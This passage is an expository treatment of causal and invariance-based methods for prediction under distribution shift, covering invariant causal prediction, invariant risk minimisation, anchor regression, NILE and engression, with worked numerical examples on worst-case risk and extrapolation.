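The last step of the earlier proof fails here. It required f\* to have the same risk in an environment P and its decoupled version Q, which held because f\* used only C. The do-predictor also uses the kit, whose relation to the disease changes between environments. If hospitals hand out kits without regard to the disease, no predictor is more accurate than the do-predictor, and its risk is at most 0.00100. Its risk is 0.00125 only when the kit depends on the disease, and other predictors do better in that environment.

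In the drug example the do-predictor had the same risk under every policy, so this problem didn't arise. The two examples have the same graph but opposite answers, so when the condition fails, an analyst needs to know the equations as well as the graph to decide whether to use all the stable variables.

Accuracy on the training environments also doesn't show whether a predictor is safe. Subbaswamy and colleagues choose among their do-predictors by error on held-out training data. In an example from Kühne and colleagues, the predictor chosen this way has a training risk of 0.25 but a worst-case risk of 0.75, while the rejected predictor has a risk of 0.67 both in training and in the worst case.

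### Estimating the worst case

Liu and colleagues instead estimate the worst-case risk of each do-predictor and choose the one with the lowest. The mutable variables could depend on their parents in infinitely many ways, but the worst case always occurs when each mutable variable is a deterministic function of its parents (Theorem 4.8), so only these functions need to be considered.

To see why, suppose there is one mutable variable and its parents' values are fixed. The predictor's expected loss is then an average over the values the mutable variable might take. An average can't exceed its largest term, so an adversary does at least as much harm by always choosing the value that gives the largest loss. In the test-kit example, the worst function assigns good kits to healthy people and faulty kits to sick ones.

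The procedure has four steps:

1. Learn enough of the causal graph from several training environments to check the graphical condition.
2. If the condition holds, use all the stable variables.
3. Otherwise, for each subset of the stable variables, fit the do-predictor and train a neural network to set the mutable variables so that the predictor's loss is as large as possible.
4. Choose the subset for which this loss is smallest.

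The first step depends on what can be learned about invariance from the training data, which is a separate problem. In the third step, any function the network finds gives a loss that can occur, but training may not find the worst one. The procedure can therefore underestimate the risk of some subsets and choose one of them by mistake. It also compares only do-predictors, and another kind of predictor might have a lower worst-case risk.

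In simulations by Liu and colleagues, predictors that used more than the parents had about half the largest error of a parent-based method. Where the graphical condition held, the largest squared error over the test environments was 0.93 with all the stable variables and 1.86 with the parent-based method. Where the condition failed, the largest error was 1.08 for the subset with the lowest estimated worst-case risk, 1.10 for the subset chosen by held-out training error, and 2.33 for the parent-based method. The 0.02 advantage of selecting by estimated worst-case risk over selecting by held-out training error was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

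With d stable variables there are 2ᵈ subsets, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. But many subsets give the same predictor. Suppose Y causes A1, A1 causes A2, and so on. Then only the included variable closest to Y matters, because the later ones add nothing to it. A chain of ten variables therefore has 1,024 subsets but only 11 different predictors, one for each possible closest variable and one for the empty subset.

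Liu and colleagues therefore group subsets whose other variables add no information about Y once the variables they share are known. Their algorithm finds the groups by going through every combination of Y's neighbours, working out which dependencies remain among the other variables, and repeating the process on those. It then needs to estimate the worst-case risk only once per group.

The reduction in computing time depends on the graph. If Y is directly connected to every stable variable, each subset is its own group, so there is no reduction. If most variables lie on a few long chains, the number of groups grows only polynomially with d, as long as the number of variables with more than two connections grows no faster than the logarithm of d. In an application to Alzheimer's disease, there were about 33.5 million subsets but only 25,307 groups, which cut the estimated computing time from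 6.4 years to 42 hours.

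## Can training data identify the worst-case optimal predictor?

So far the analyst has mostly known the causal model, and the question was which predictor is minimax for a given set of interventions. In practice the analyst has data, and several causal models with different minimax predictors may fit the data equally well. More data of the same kind won't help the analyst choose between them.

Suppose all the noise in the running example is Gaussian and the data come from a single hospital. The following model then produces exactly the same distribution of X1, X2 and Y:

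X2 := noise with variance 3
Y := (2/3)·X2 + noise with variance 2/3
X1 := 0.5·Y + noise with variance 0.5

In this reversed model, the laboratory reading causes the illness, and the illness causes the exposure. If T contains all interventions on X1 and X2, the minimax predictor is X1 in the original model and (2/3)·X2 in the reversed one. No linear predictor has a finite worst-case risk in both models. We can reject the reversed model because we know what laboratory readings are, but we couldn't reject it from the data alone.

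Christiansen and colleagues define distribution generalisation to separate the two questions. A training distribution admits generalisation to a set of interventions if, for every ε > 0, there is a single function f with

W(f) ≤ (lowest possible worst-case risk) + ε

in every model that reproduces the training distribution. These models come from a class that the analyst specifies, so background knowledge can make generalisation possible by excluding models like the reversed one.

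### Is it enough to know the causal function?

Proposition 4.3 of Christiansen and colleagues gives conditions under which generalisation is possible. The training data must determine the causal function at every covariate value that can occur in training, and the interventions must not produce values outside that region. If they do, the analyst also needs an assumption about how the function extrapolates. The set of interventions must also be what they call well-behaved, which means that either at least one intervention removes the confounding, or all of them preserve it, as shifts do, so that the hidden confounder enters the covariates through the same term as in training.

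If one intervention removes the confounding, the causal function, which the analyst already knows, is minimax. If every intervention preserves the confounding, the analyst can work out what each would do to the data. In the schooling example, someone who knows that the causal slope is 1 can compute each person's error, Y − X, and simulate a shift by adding s to both schooling and income, which leaves the errors unchanged. The analyst can then look for the slope that predicts best on the simulated data.

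Other interventions can make generalisation impossible even if the analyst knows the causal function exactly (Proposition 4.2). This happens in the earlier example of a government that assigns schooling based on family background, because the best slope depends on σ, which the analyst can't learn from the training data.

Knowing the causal function isn't always necessary either. Anchor regression finds the minimax predictor for certain shifts without it.

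### Invariant causal prediction

Data from several environments can rule out models that a single environment can't. Peters and colleagues use such data to look for the parents of Y in a method called invariant causal prediction:

1. Group the data by environment and choose a significance level α, such as 5%.
2. For every subset of the covariates, including the empty one, test whether the regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and the same error distribution in all environments.
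3. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
4. Output the covariates that appear in every subset kept.

One version of the test fits a regression to data from all environments but one and checks whether its errors in the remaining environment are larger than chance would explain. A faster version fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the means and variances of its errors across environments.

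With probability at least 1 − α, every covariate in the output is a parent of Y. If nobody intervened on Y and nothing confounds it, the set of parents is invariant, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. When the test keeps the set of parents, the output can contain only parents, because every covariate in the output belongs to all the kept subsets.

With ten covariates, the method runs 1,024 tests, but it needs no correction for multiple testing because the guarantee can fail only if the test of the true parent set gives the wrong result. The analyst doesn't need to know which variables the interventions affected, but the grouping into environments must not depend on Y or its effects. Sorting patients into "mild" and "severe", for example, would invalidate the method.

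The guarantee doesn't promise that the output contains all the parents, or any of them. With a single environment every comparison is trivial, so the method keeps the empty set and outputs nothing. It can also output nothing after interventions on every parent. In an example from Peters and colleagues, written here with X1 and X3 as the parents,

Y := X1 + X3 + e
X3 := −X1 + noise

where the noise has the same distribution as X1. Setting either parent to zero leaves the distribution of Y as it was, so the empty set is invariant.

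Such exact cancellation is rare. For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues prove that the method finds all the parents, given enough data, if a separate intervention changes the mean or noise of each covariate. A single intervention on the parent furthest downstream is also enough if every other parent directly affects it, except for coincidental parameter values. Interventions on effects of Y only rule out those effects as parents.

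### Subset search

A list of covariates that are almost certainly parents is useful to a scientist, but predictions based only on those covariates can be poor. To predict better, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues use a subset search that also tests every subset for invariance but then picks, of those that pass, the one with the lowest prediction error on held-out training data.

In the running example there are four subsets. With enough data, the two methods give the following results.

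| What differs between the training hospitals | Invariant subsets | Invariant causal prediction | Subset search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | No covariates | X1 and X2 |
| Exposure | {X1}, {X1, X2} | X1 | X1 and X2 |
| Machines | Empty set, {X1} | No covariates | X1 |
| Exposure and machines | {X1} | X1 | X1 |

When only the machines differ, invariant causal prediction leaves out exposure too, because severity has the same distribution in every hospital. The resulting predictor uses no covariates and has a risk of 2, whereas subset search finds the parent predictor, which has a risk of 1. When nothing differs, the risks are 2 and 0.5, respectively. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues use the case of identical environments to argue that invariant causal prediction performs very badly at this task, though they acknowledge that its purpose is to discover causes.

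In the second row, subset search picks a predictor that uses X2 because the machines didn't drift in training, but they may drift later. Invariant causal prediction gives the parent predictor here, which does better if the drift variance exceeds 2.

Invariant causal prediction is cautious, but its output isn't always safe, because the covariates shared by all invariant subsets may not form an invariant subset themselves. Suppose the data include exposure twice, in milligrams and in grams. Either column alone is an invariant subset, but the two subsets share no covariates, so the output is empty. If exposure varies between hospitals, the empty set isn't invariant, and predicting the average severity for everyone will fail wherever exposure is unusually high.

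### Which subsets are invariant?

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, describes all the invariant subsets for models without hidden confounders. A subset is invariant exactly when it contains all the parents of Y and no descendants of Y, provided the environments differ enough to expose every subset that omits a parent or includes a descendant.

Each of the middle rows of the table violates one condition. If only exposure differs, the problem with using the laboratory reading goes undetected, so {X1, X2} passes. If only the machines differ, the omission of X1 goes undetected, so the empty set passes.

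Even when both conditions hold, the parents are usually not the only invariant subset, though they are the unique smallest one. Adding the patient's height, or any other covariate that Y doesn't affect, to the parents gives another invariant subset. This ambiguity doesn't worsen predictions in large samples. The added covariates carry no information about Y once the parents are known, so all the invariant subsets give the same predictor.

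Patel's first condition isn't always desirable for prediction, because it also rules out children of Y that nobody will tamper with in future.

The invariance tests are less reliable than the theory. In Patel's simulations with 1,000 observations and eight covariates, the population results held in every run when estimation error was small. But two natural invariance tests, run at a nominal 5% level, rejected truly invariant subsets 49.3% and 100% of the time. The proof of Peters and colleagues' 95% guarantee requires a valid test, so the guarantee would drop to about 51% with the first test and 0% with the second. Patel's preferred test reduces the excess false rejections but doesn't eliminate them.

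Differences between environments can also provide direct evidence of each covariate's role. In *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026) compare two explanations for each covariate. Either it affects Y with a coefficient shared by all environments, or it responds to Y with a coefficient that can differ between environments. Their conditions for identifying the correct division of covariates resemble Patel's. Omitting true causes must change the mean or variance of the residual, and adding effects of Y must introduce an association whose strength differs between environments.

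### The cost of searching

Invariant causal prediction and subset search both test every subset of the covariates, and thirty covariates have more than a billion subsets. Peters and colleagues suggest several shortcuts. If the empty set passes, the search can stop, because the output will be empty. An analyst who assumes that Y has at most three parents among 100 covariates has about 167,000 subsets to test. The analyst can also discard most covariates first with an ordinary variable-selection method. If this step keeps all the parents with probability at least 1 − α, the final guarantee weakens to 1 − 2α.

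Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, replace the enumeration with an optimisation problem. They score each subset by how much its regression coefficients and error variance differ between environments. For each covariate, they look for the lowest score among the subsets that exclude it. If that score is large, every invariant subset includes the covariate, so it must be a parent.

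The search uses a branch-and-bound algorithm, which discards groups of subsets once it can show that none of them beats the best score found so far. If it stops early, it still gives a bound on how far that score is from the optimum. It can take exponential time on hard problems, so it improves speed in practice but doesn't guarantee it. In simulations, the method found more of the true parents than invariant causal prediction did while keeping false discoveries under control.

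### Invariant risk minimisation

Selecting covariates makes little sense for photographs, because no single pixel is a cause or an effect of what the photograph shows. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation for such data. The method learns a representation, which is a function that turns the raw input into features, and a predictor that uses these features. The same predictor must be the best for these features in every training environment. Among the pairs that meet this condition, the method chooses the one with the lowest total training error.

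This is hard to compute because every candidate representation requires another optimisation in each environment. The practical version instead adds a penalty to the training error. For each environment, the penalty is the squared rate at which the error would change if all the predictions were scaled up slightly. With squared error and variables centred at zero, the penalty is zero when the prediction errors are uncorrelated with the predictions.

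In the running example, take the predictor a·X1 + b·X2 and a hospital where the machine drifts with variance V. The penalty is zero when

(a + b)(1 − a − b) + b(1 − b) − b²(1 + V) = 0

With one hospital, many predictors satisfy this equation, including ordinary regression. If two hospitals have different values of V, subtracting one equation from the other shows that b² times the difference in V is zero, so b must be 0, and a must then be 0 or 1. The method chooses a = 1, the parent predictor, because it has the lower error.

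Unlike invariant causal prediction, the method also works when the noise in Y has a different variance in each environment. In the earlier example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a test for equal error distributions would reject even the true parent.

Two environments were enough here because only one covariate was unreliable. Arjovsky and colleagues have a more general theorem for linear representations. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) summarises it as showing that a predictor that is invariant across sufficiently diverse training environments is also invariant in all the others.

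Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many training environments invariant risk minimization needs in a classification model with labels 1 and −1. The input mixes stable features, which have the same relation to the label in every environment, with changing features, whose relation to the label varies. If the mixing is linear and there are more training environments than changing features, the method finds the best predictor that uses only the stable features. Otherwise, it relies on the changing ones.

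A small example shows why the number matters. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a classifier that tells cows from camels by the landscape behind them. Let y be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and suppose the classifier sees how green the ground is and how cloudy the sky is, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. In one country, greenness averages 3y and cloudiness averages y. In another, greenness averages y and cloudiness averages 3y. Each feature's relation to the label changes between countries, but their sum averages 4y with noise variance 2 in both.

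The sum therefore looks perfectly invariant, and its sign identifies the animal 99.8% of the time. In a third country where both averages are −y, the same rule is right only 8% of the time. Adding that country to the training data would expose the problem. In general, each environment imposes one equation on the weights of the changing features, and some combination of weights will usually satisfy all the equations if there are at least as many weights as equations. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a combination can have a lower training error than the best predictor based on stable features, so the training objective can favor it.

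An image can contain thousands of background features, but few datasets come from thousands of environments. The problem is worse with nonlinear representations. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the right one on the training distribution and nearly minimises the penalised objective. In environments different enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinary classifier, and its accuracy is almost zero if the background correlations have reversed.

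This theorem shows that a bad solution exists, but it does not show that training would find it. The objective barely distinguishes the bad solution from the good one, so if training finds the good one, the reason must be something else, such as the choice of model. The penalty is also only a substitute for the original condition, and Patel notes that it does not necessarily capture the intended invariance. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) examines this question.

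### Predicting without knowing which covariate is the cause

Hidden confounding makes the causal function much harder to find. Peters and colleagues extend their method to this case by testing whether any coefficients give errors with the same distribution in every environment. The guarantee still holds, but ordinary regression can no longer find those coefficients.

The boosted control function of Gnecco and colleagues offers a way round the problem when the data don't determine the causal function. In the earlier example,

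X1 := Z + v1
X2 := Z + v2
Y := X1 + v1 + w

where Z is an outside variable that the analyst observes only in training. We can rewrite the last equation as Y := X2 + (2v1 − v2 + w). Read as a causal model, the new version makes X2 the cause of Y and gives X1 no effect. Both versions produce the same data for every value of Z, so no amount of variation in Z can tell them apart. The causal function has a risk of 2 in the first version and 6 in the second.

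If only Z will shift, the analyst doesn't need to choose between them. Raising Z by one unit raises X1, X2 and Y by one unit each, so shifts in Z don't change a linear predictor's error as long as its weights add up to one. The analyst can find the best of these predictors by regressing Y − X2 on X1 − X2. The slope is 1.5 whichever covariate is the cause, which gives the same predictor as before, 1.5·X1 − 0.5·X2.

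The general construction keeps what can be learned from the data about the effect of shifts in Z, then adds the best guess of the hidden error based on the combinations of covariates that Z doesn't shift. Gnecco and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for the training distribution to determine the resulting predictor, and these conditions allow the causal function to be nonlinear. Their estimation method can use standard tools such as random forests or neural networks.

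Z can also be a label for the hospital, but then the number of hospitals limits the protection. Ten hospitals that differ only in their average covariate values can differ in at most nine independent directions, so with fifty covariates, most directions of shift remain untested.

### What if the shifts take a new direction?

Kostin and colleagues study how well an analyst can still predict when test shifts move the covariates in directions that the training shifts never did. They use the linear model X = A + η and Y = βᵀX + ξ, which also underlies the earlier formula for bounded shifts. The training data determine β only along the directions in which A varied. Any vector perpendicular to those directions can be added to β, because a change in the assumed confounding can offset it exactly.

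For each predictor, they therefore take the worst case over both the shifts and all the models that fit the training data. This worst case would be infinite without a limit on β, so they assume its length is at most a known constant C.

The schooling example shows what follows. Suppose the data come from one country, with no shifts at all, and the analyst knows only that the effect of schooling on income lies between −2 and 2. The true effect is 1. A new policy will shift schooling by an amount with mean zero and a variance of up to V. If the effect is β, a predictor with slope b has an additional risk of V(β − b)². For a positive slope the worst possibility is β = −2, so the overall worst-case risk is

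6 − 6b + 2b² + V(2 + b)²

The first three terms are the risk on the training distribution. The best slope is (3 − 2V)/(2 + V) for V below 1.5, and zero for any larger V.

| Slope | Worst-case risk over effects from −2 to 2 | The same at V = 10 | Actual risk at V = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore schooling) | 6 + 4V | 46 | 16 |
| 1 (causal function) | 2 + 9V | 92 | 2 |
| 1.5 (ordinary regression) | 1.5 + 12.25V | 124 | 4 |

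Schooling is a parent of income, but when V exceeds 1.5, the optimal predictor doesn't use it and predicts the average income for everyone. The predictor's worst-case risk still grows in proportion to V, because the shifts change income by an amount that the analyst can't predict.

Kostin and colleagues prove the same pattern for any number of covariates (Theorem 3.1). As shifts in familiar directions grow, the best achievable risk levels off. When shifts in new directions are large enough, the best achievable risk is a constant plus the size of those shifts times the square of the greatest possible length of the unknown part of β, and the optimal predictor gives the new directions no weight. It gives them some weight when the new shifts are smaller. Without new shifts, it is the usual minimax predictor for shifts in familiar directions.

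This also explains why anchor regression does badly against large shifts in new directions. Like least squares, it usually keeps some weight on those directions, so its worst-case risk grows faster than necessary. If all the test shifts are in new directions, anchor regression and least squares can be about equally bad.

The advice to ignore a parent depends heavily on the assumed limit for β, which treats positive and negative effects alike. In the schooling example, an analyst who knows that schooling doesn't lower income can restrict the effect to between 0 and 2. For any V of at least 1, the best slope is then 1, the middle of that range, with a worst-case risk of 2 + V. At V = 10, that risk is 12 instead of 46. The last column of the table also shows that ignoring schooling is the worst of the three choices if the effect is 1.

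Data from a second country with a different average level of schooling and the same confounding would help even more, because they would determine the causal slope and reduce the best achievable worst-case risk at V = 10 to just under 2.

### Does robust prediction require a causal model?

The results so far derive a robust predictor from causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a converse in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an agent that adapts its decisions to a large set of distributional shifts and measure its regret, the gap between its performance and the best possible in each shifted environment. If the regret is small across all the shifts, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of how the data arise, and if the regret is zero, the model is exact.

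The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. For example, the two models at the start of this section imply the same predictions on the training data. But if someone randomises X2, the best predictor uses only X1 in the original model and both covariates in the reversed model. We can therefore tell which model a well-adapted predictor fits by seeing which covariates it uses after the intervention.

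The theorem doesn't imply that every worst-case optimal predictor contains a causal model. It applies to agents that do nearly as well as possible after every shift, whereas a fixed predictor can be worst-case optimal just by minimizing its largest risk. In the running example, the parent predictor is minimax but has substantial regret in an unshifted hospital, where its risk is 1 and 0.5 is possible. The boosted control function is worst-case optimal under shifts of Z, but it doesn't identify whether X1 or X2 is the cause.

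## What happens when interventions push covariates outside the training range?

The case for the causal function is strongest when interventions are strong. If a policy can set exposure to any value, the minimax predictor has to equal the causal function at every value. But the training data reveal that function only on the support, the region of covariate values that training can produce. A linear function's values on a short interval determine the rest of it, but a nonlinear function could take any values beyond the last data point. This problem arises even when a covariate's support is unbounded, because a finite dataset has a largest value.

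In a nonlinear variant of the running example, exposure lies between 2 and 5 in the training data, and severity is Y := f(X1) + e, where e has variance 1 and f(x) = x² in that range. A policy now sets exposure to 6, and an analyst who extends the curve predicts 36. The risk is 1 if the true function follows the same curve and 11² + 1 = 122 if severity levels off at 25, but the training data are the same in both cases.

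### No guarantee for continuous functions

Christiansen and colleagues show in Proposition 4.7 that predicting outside the training range has no general solution. Suppose f can be any continuous function, and the interventions are well-behaved but reach a region outside the training support. Then for every predictor and every number c, some model fits the training data perfectly but gives that predictor a worst-case risk at least c above the best possible. This is true even if the analyst knows f exactly on the training support.

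The proof constructs such a model:

1. Take any predictor, and a region B outside the support that some intervention reaches with probability p.
2. Leave the causal function as it was on the support. In B, set it equal to the predictor plus a gap G, and join the pieces with a continuous curve.
3. Leave the rest of the model alone. The training distribution doesn't change, because training never reaches the altered part of the function.
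4. Apply the intervention. The predictor is now off by G, in addition to the noise, whenever X lands in B. The new causal function still has risk σ², the variance of the noise.

A gap of (σ + √(2σ² + c))/√p is large enough. With σ = 1 and c = 98, this is 11 if the intervention always lands in B, and 110 if it does so 1% of the time.

If one of the interventions removes the confounding, the causal function is still minimax in each of these models, but that function differs between models.

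A covariate that responds to the outcome can sometimes help. Suppose the laboratory reading X2 := Y + n is available and nobody tampers with the machine. If severity levels off at 25 when exposure is 6, predicting with the reading alone gives a risk of 1, because it measures severity directly. The regression from the training data, 0.5·X1² + 0.5·X2, has a risk of 30.75. The reading works because a severity of 25 is within the range the machine has measured. Above that range, the analyst would have to extrapolate the machine's response. Proposition 4.7 doesn't cover this case, since setting X1 alone is not a well-behaved intervention when the covariates include a child of Y.

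### When an outside variable takes a new value

Interventions can also reach the covariates through an outside variable A, such as the anchor in anchor regression. The analyst then has to know how A moves X. Take the confounded example again, but let A act through a function g:

X := g(A) + H + noise
Y := X + 2H + noise

In training, A lies between −1 and 1, and g(a) = a on that range. The analyst knows the causal function is linear with slope 1. In the test environment, someone sets A to 2. The best slope then depends on g(2), which the analyst can't learn from the training data.

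| g(2) | Best slope | Lowest risk | Risk of a slope of 1.33 | Risk of the causal function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.9 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 4.96 | 15 | 5 |

An analyst who assumes that g continues as a straight line will choose a slope of 1.33. This slope has lower risk than the causal function if the assumption is right, but three times the causal function's risk if g(2) is 10.

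Proposition 4.9 of Christiansen and colleagues generalises the example. Suppose f is linear, g is continuous, and the interventions set A to values in a bounded set that extends beyond A's training range. If hidden confounding makes the noise terms of X and Y correlated, the causal function is not minimax in any such model. But every other linear function can do arbitrarily badly in some model that fits the training data. A government that assigns schooling by family background faces the same dilemma.

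The guarantee holds again if the analyst knows g at the new values of A and either knows f at the resulting covariate values or can extrapolate it to them. A label such as the hospital's name gives no basis for extrapolation, because nothing about hospitals one to ten determines how the covariates will shift in hospital eleven. Christiansen and colleagues conclude that anchor regression can't be expected to work in nonlinear models without strong restrictions on g.

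### Restricting the function

The most direct remedy is to collect data over a wider range. Christiansen and colleagues regard data augmentation, such as rotating or recolouring training images, as a way of widening the support. Augmentation requires knowing the right outcome for the altered cases, which is easy for a rotated picture of a cow but not for a patient with twice the exposure.

Where there is no training data, every fitted model extrapolates in some way, whether or not the analyst chose how. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, compare the usual behaviours. Tree-based methods, which include the anchor boosting variant of anchor regression, typically predict a constant beyond the edge of the data. Linear models continue in a straight line. Neural networks can fit the training data almost perfectly but extrapolate differently from one training run to the next.

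Under Proposition 4.4 of Christiansen and colleagues, an exact guarantee requires that any two functions the analyst considers possible be identical everywhere if they agree on the support. If the training data also determine the causal function on the support, generalisation is possible for every well-behaved set of interventions, however far they move the covariates.

Two kinds of function meet this requirement. The first is weighted sums of a fixed list of functions, such as 1, x and x², provided the data vary enough to determine the weights. The second is smooth functions that continue in a straight line outside the support, with the slope they had at the edge. In the severity example, the quadratic gives 36 at an exposure of 6 and 100 at an exposure of 10, while the straight continuation gives 35 and 75. Either assumption produces an exact guarantee, but they can't both be right, and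 their predictions differ more the further the exposure is from the support.

### Bounded slopes

A weaker assumption is that the slope of the causal function never exceeds K in absolute value. This limits how wrong a prediction outside the support can be, though it doesn't determine the function there. If interventions can move covariates at most a distance δ from the support, two such functions that agree at the edge can differ by at most 2δK, since one may rise with slope K while the other falls with slope −K.

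Suppose at least one intervention removes the confounding, so the causal function is minimax. Take any predictor that satisfies the slope limit and equals the causal function on the support. By Proposition 4.5, its worst-case risk exceeds the best possible by at most

4δ²K² + 4δKσ

The first term is the square of 2δK. The second accounts for interventions under which the prediction error is correlated with the noise, and is zero if every intervention removes the confounding. In the original running example, Y := X1 + e, the slope and the noise variance are both 1. With K = 1, the bounds are as follows.

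| Distance from the support | Bound on the excess risk | Bound if all interventions remove the confounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 |

Since the best possible worst-case risk is 1, the guarantee is useful at a distance of 0.1 and nearly worthless at a distance of 1.

Christiansen and colleagues leave open how tight their bounds are, but this one can't be improved in general. Suppose the noise is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and an intervention moves everyone with noise −1 to one unit above the training range and everyone with noise 1 to one unit below it. If the true function reverses direction at both edges of the range while the predictor continues in a straight line, every prediction is off by 3. The risk is then 9, which is 8 above the optimum.

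But an analyst can do better by using the bound to choose the extrapolation. A predictor that stays flat outside the support is off by at most δK instead of 2δK, so its excess risk is at most 0.21 at a distance of 0.1 and 3 at a distance of 1.

Proposition 4.6 covers interventions that all preserve the confounding, such as shifts. If the analyst uses the minimax predictor for one model that fits the data, its excess risk under any other model that fits is at most 12δ²K² + 32δKσ. With K = σ = 1, this bound is 3.32 at a distance of δ = 0.1 and 44 at δ = 1, which is too loose to be much use. At δ = 0.1, the causal function, extended in any way that respects the slope limit, has a worst-case risk of at most 1.44, and its excess risk can't be larger than that because risk is never negative. The bound in Proposition 4.6 is the smaller of the two only when δ is below about 0.035.

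### NILE: continuing in a straight line

Christiansen and colleagues turned the straight-line assumption into a method called NILE, for "Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator". It handles a single covariate X with a hidden confounder, and it needs an outside variable A that affects Y only through X. The method works as follows:

1. Record the smallest and largest values of X in the data. Between them, write the causal function as a weighted sum of smooth, bump-shaped curves called B-splines. Outside them, continue it as a straight line.
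2. Transform A with an equally large set of B-splines. This gives as many instruments as there are unknown weights.
3. Choose the weights that minimise the sum of three terms: the squared errors, λ times the squared part of the errors that A predicts, and a penalty on the curvature of the function.
4. Set the strength of the smoothing by cross-validation.
5. Increase λ from zero until a statistical test, at the 5% level, no longer detects that A predicts the errors. Strengthen the curvature penalty by a factor of 1 + λ to keep it in proportion, and use the resulting weights.

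The first two terms in step 3 are closely related to the anchor regression objective with γ = 1 + λ, so increasing λ again moves the estimate from ordinary regression towards instrumental variables regression. Step 5 keeps the estimate as close to ordinary regression as the test allows. Going straight to instrumental variables regression would be risky with so many instruments. In the extreme case of one instrument per observation, A would appear to predict the errors perfectly, and the estimate would be the same as in ordinary regression.

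Christiansen and colleagues prove that NILE's worst-case risk approaches the lowest possible value as the sample grows, if one of the interventions removes the confounding. They assume that the range and the smoothing settings are fixed in advance. They also assume that the mean square of X is bounded across the interventions, that A influences X strongly enough, and that the causal function continues in a straight line beyond that range.

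In their simulations, each dataset had 200 observations from

Y := f(X) + 0.3·H + 0.2·noise

where H also affected X. Interventions set X to values up to 2 in either direction, while its standard deviation in training was about 0.58. For each setting they drew 100 different functions f, all of them straight outside the middle 90% of the training data. They compared NILE with a nonparametric instrumental variables method and with an ordinary regression that also continued in a straight line.

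Without confounding, NILE was indistinguishable from ordinary regression, and the average λ was 0.015. The average λ rose to 2.4 and 5.1 at the two stronger levels of confounding, where NILE performed better under strong interventions. The nonparametric method was slightly better within the range of the data but got worse outside it. When A had no influence on X, NILE again matched ordinary regression, so it avoided the erratic estimates that weak instruments usually cause.

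These functions suited the method because they met its main assumption. In a further test, the functions curved outside the middle 90% of the data, with a curvature of up to 4 in either direction. Predictions under strong interventions got worse as the curvature increased, but extrapolating linearly was still better than not doing so. With a curvature of 4, a function moves 2 units away from its tangent over a distance of 1, so following the tangent gives a squared error of 4, about 90 times the optimal risk of 0.043.

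In the doctoral thesis *Causality and Generalizability*, Jakobsen (2021), one of NILE's developers, claims only for specific setups that NILE has lower error than other nonparametric instrumental variables methods. NILE extends in principle to several covariates, but the computation becomes burdensome even for a few.

### Engression: noise that enters first

Shen and Meinshausen use the noise itself as a source of information about what lies beyond the data. Most of the theory so far assumes that the noise comes after the nonlinear function, as in Y := g(X) + η. They assume that it comes before:

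Y := g(X + η)

For example, severity might depend on the dose a patient's body absorbs, X + η, rather than on the recorded exposure X. Some patients at the highest recorded exposure would then have absorbed more than that, and their outcomes would show the effects of doses above the recorded range.

Let g(x) = x², with η uniform between −1 and 1 and recorded exposure again running from 2 to 5. We can recover g(6) in three steps.

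1. Since g is increasing and η has median zero, the median severity at each exposure x is g(x). This gives g between 2 and 5.
2. At an exposure of 3, the highest severity is 16, which is the median severity at an exposure of 4. The largest value of η is therefore 1. Doing the same for other quantiles gives the rest of the noise distribution.
3. At an exposure of 5, the highest severity is 36. This comes from η = 1, so g(6) = 36.

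Theorem 2 of Shen and Meinshausen states the general result for one covariate whose training support has an upper limit. If g is nonlinear and strictly monotone, and the noise is symmetric and at most η_max, their method recovers g up to a distance of η_max beyond the support. If the noise is unbounded, the training distribution determines g everywhere (Theorem 1). If the noise is instead added after g is applied, the same assumptions leave g completely undetermined outside the support.

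An ordinary regression can't use this information, because it fits only the mean. Engression instead fits the whole distribution of Y given X. A neural network takes X and a random number and produces a simulated outcome. Training minimises

E|Y − Ŷ| − ½·E|Ŷ − Ŷ′|

where Ŷ and Ŷ′ are two simulated outcomes for the same X. The first term rewards simulations close to the real outcome, and the second rewards them for being spread out. Together they are smallest when the simulated distribution matches the real one.

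Engression's gain over regression is limited. Suppose the slope of g is known to lie between 0 and 1, and η is uniform between −1 and 1. At a distance of 1 beyond the support, two regression functions that both fit the data perfectly can disagree by 1. Two engression fits agree exactly on the median there, but can disagree by 0.25 on the mean, which also depends on g at larger inputs. At a distance of 3, the disagreement is 3 for regression and 2 for both engression estimates. Minimising squared error requires the mean, so the relevant gain for worst-case squared error is the one for the mean, which is the smaller of the two at a distance of 1.

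Noise that enters first also changes the minimax problem. In the example, the variance of severity is about 33 at an exposure of 5 and 48 at an exposure of 6, and it grows without limit as exposure rises. If exposure can be arbitrarily high, every predictor therefore has infinite worst-case risk.

The training data can count against the assumption but can't confirm it. If the noise enters first, outcomes should be more spread out where g is steeper, so a constant spread around a curve would contradict the assumption. But a model in which the noise enters last, with a spread that depends on exposure, can reproduce the same training distribution and have any median at an exposure of 6.

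Shen and Meinshausen analyse one case in which the assumption is false. The true function is quadratic, noise is added after the function is applied, and the training data contain only two values of X. As the sample grows, engression converges to the straight line through the average outcomes at those two values. For the function x² + x, observed at 2 and 4, that line predicts 34 at x = 6, but the true value is 42. More data at the same two points would not reduce this error of 8. They still consider the line a useful fallback, since ordinary regression with a quadratic has no unique solution here.

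In a test on air-quality data, networks were trained to predict one pollutant from another, using only the lowest quarter of the predictor's values. Engression's predictions stayed close to the held-out data for some distance beyond the training range before diverging. Least squares with the same network architectures gave predictions that varied widely between runs, especially with more layers. But engression assumes that the noise is independent of the covariates, so it does not protect against hidden confounding.

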